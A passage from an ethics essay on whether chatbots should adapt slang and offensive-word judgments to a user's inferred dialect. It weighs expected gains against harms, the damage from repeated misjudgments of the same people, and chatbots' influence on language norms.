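At 61% confidence, with 10 points gained if the inference is right and 10 lost if it is wrong, adapting gains about 2.2 points on average. If offending Sam would lose 30 points, an 8% chance that he objects is enough to reverse the decision. A user who knows Sam well can judge that chance much better than the system can infer it from the user's dialect, since the two friends may have grown up in different countries.

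The risk also grows with the size of the audience. If each of ten people in a group chat has an independent 5% chance of objecting to a word, the chance that at least one objects is about 40%. A chatbot might therefore repeat a user's slang in a private conversation but suggest a safer word for a song lyric or a company announcement. It can tell from the request which of these it is writing, without learning anything about the user's background.

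### Mistakes repeated across many conversations

If a chatbot with millions of users adapted a million times at 61% confidence, it would be wrong about 390,000 times. Having more users doesn't by itself change the threshold, because the benefits grow along with the harms. But the rule fails when mistakes do more damage together than they would separately.

This can happen when the same people are misjudged repeatedly. Suppose 100 users each have 100 conversations, and the chatbot misjudges 39% of them. If the mistakes fell at random, each user would experience about 39. If the chatbot instead applied the same group norm to everyone every time, the total would be the same, but 61 users would experience no mistakes and 39 would be misjudged in every conversation. Those 39 might include the Black disabled person who hears "spaz" as a slur, and whom a rule for AAE speakers would misjudge every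 time the word came up. Letting users correct the chatbot once, and remembering the correction, would prevent most of these repeated mistakes.

Small slights can also add up across society. Basu quotes the philosopher Tommie Shelby, who argues that lesser racial wrongs can together heavily burden people's lives. Ordinarily, different people make these assumptions, so someone misjudged in one shop may be treated well in the next. A widely used chatbot could make the same assumption about the same people at work, at school and at home.

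Chatbots can influence norms as well as follow them. Leibo and colleagues warn that if a companion chatbot joins in with a user's extremist jokes, the user may conclude that such jokes are normal in their community. Norms about milder language could shift in the same way. Warning every American about "spaz" might spread the British view of the word, while never warning them might help preserve the American view. Localization could also slow changes in local norms. New Zealanders have come to object more to "retard" since 2013, and this might have happened more slowly if a chatbot had kept to that year's standards.
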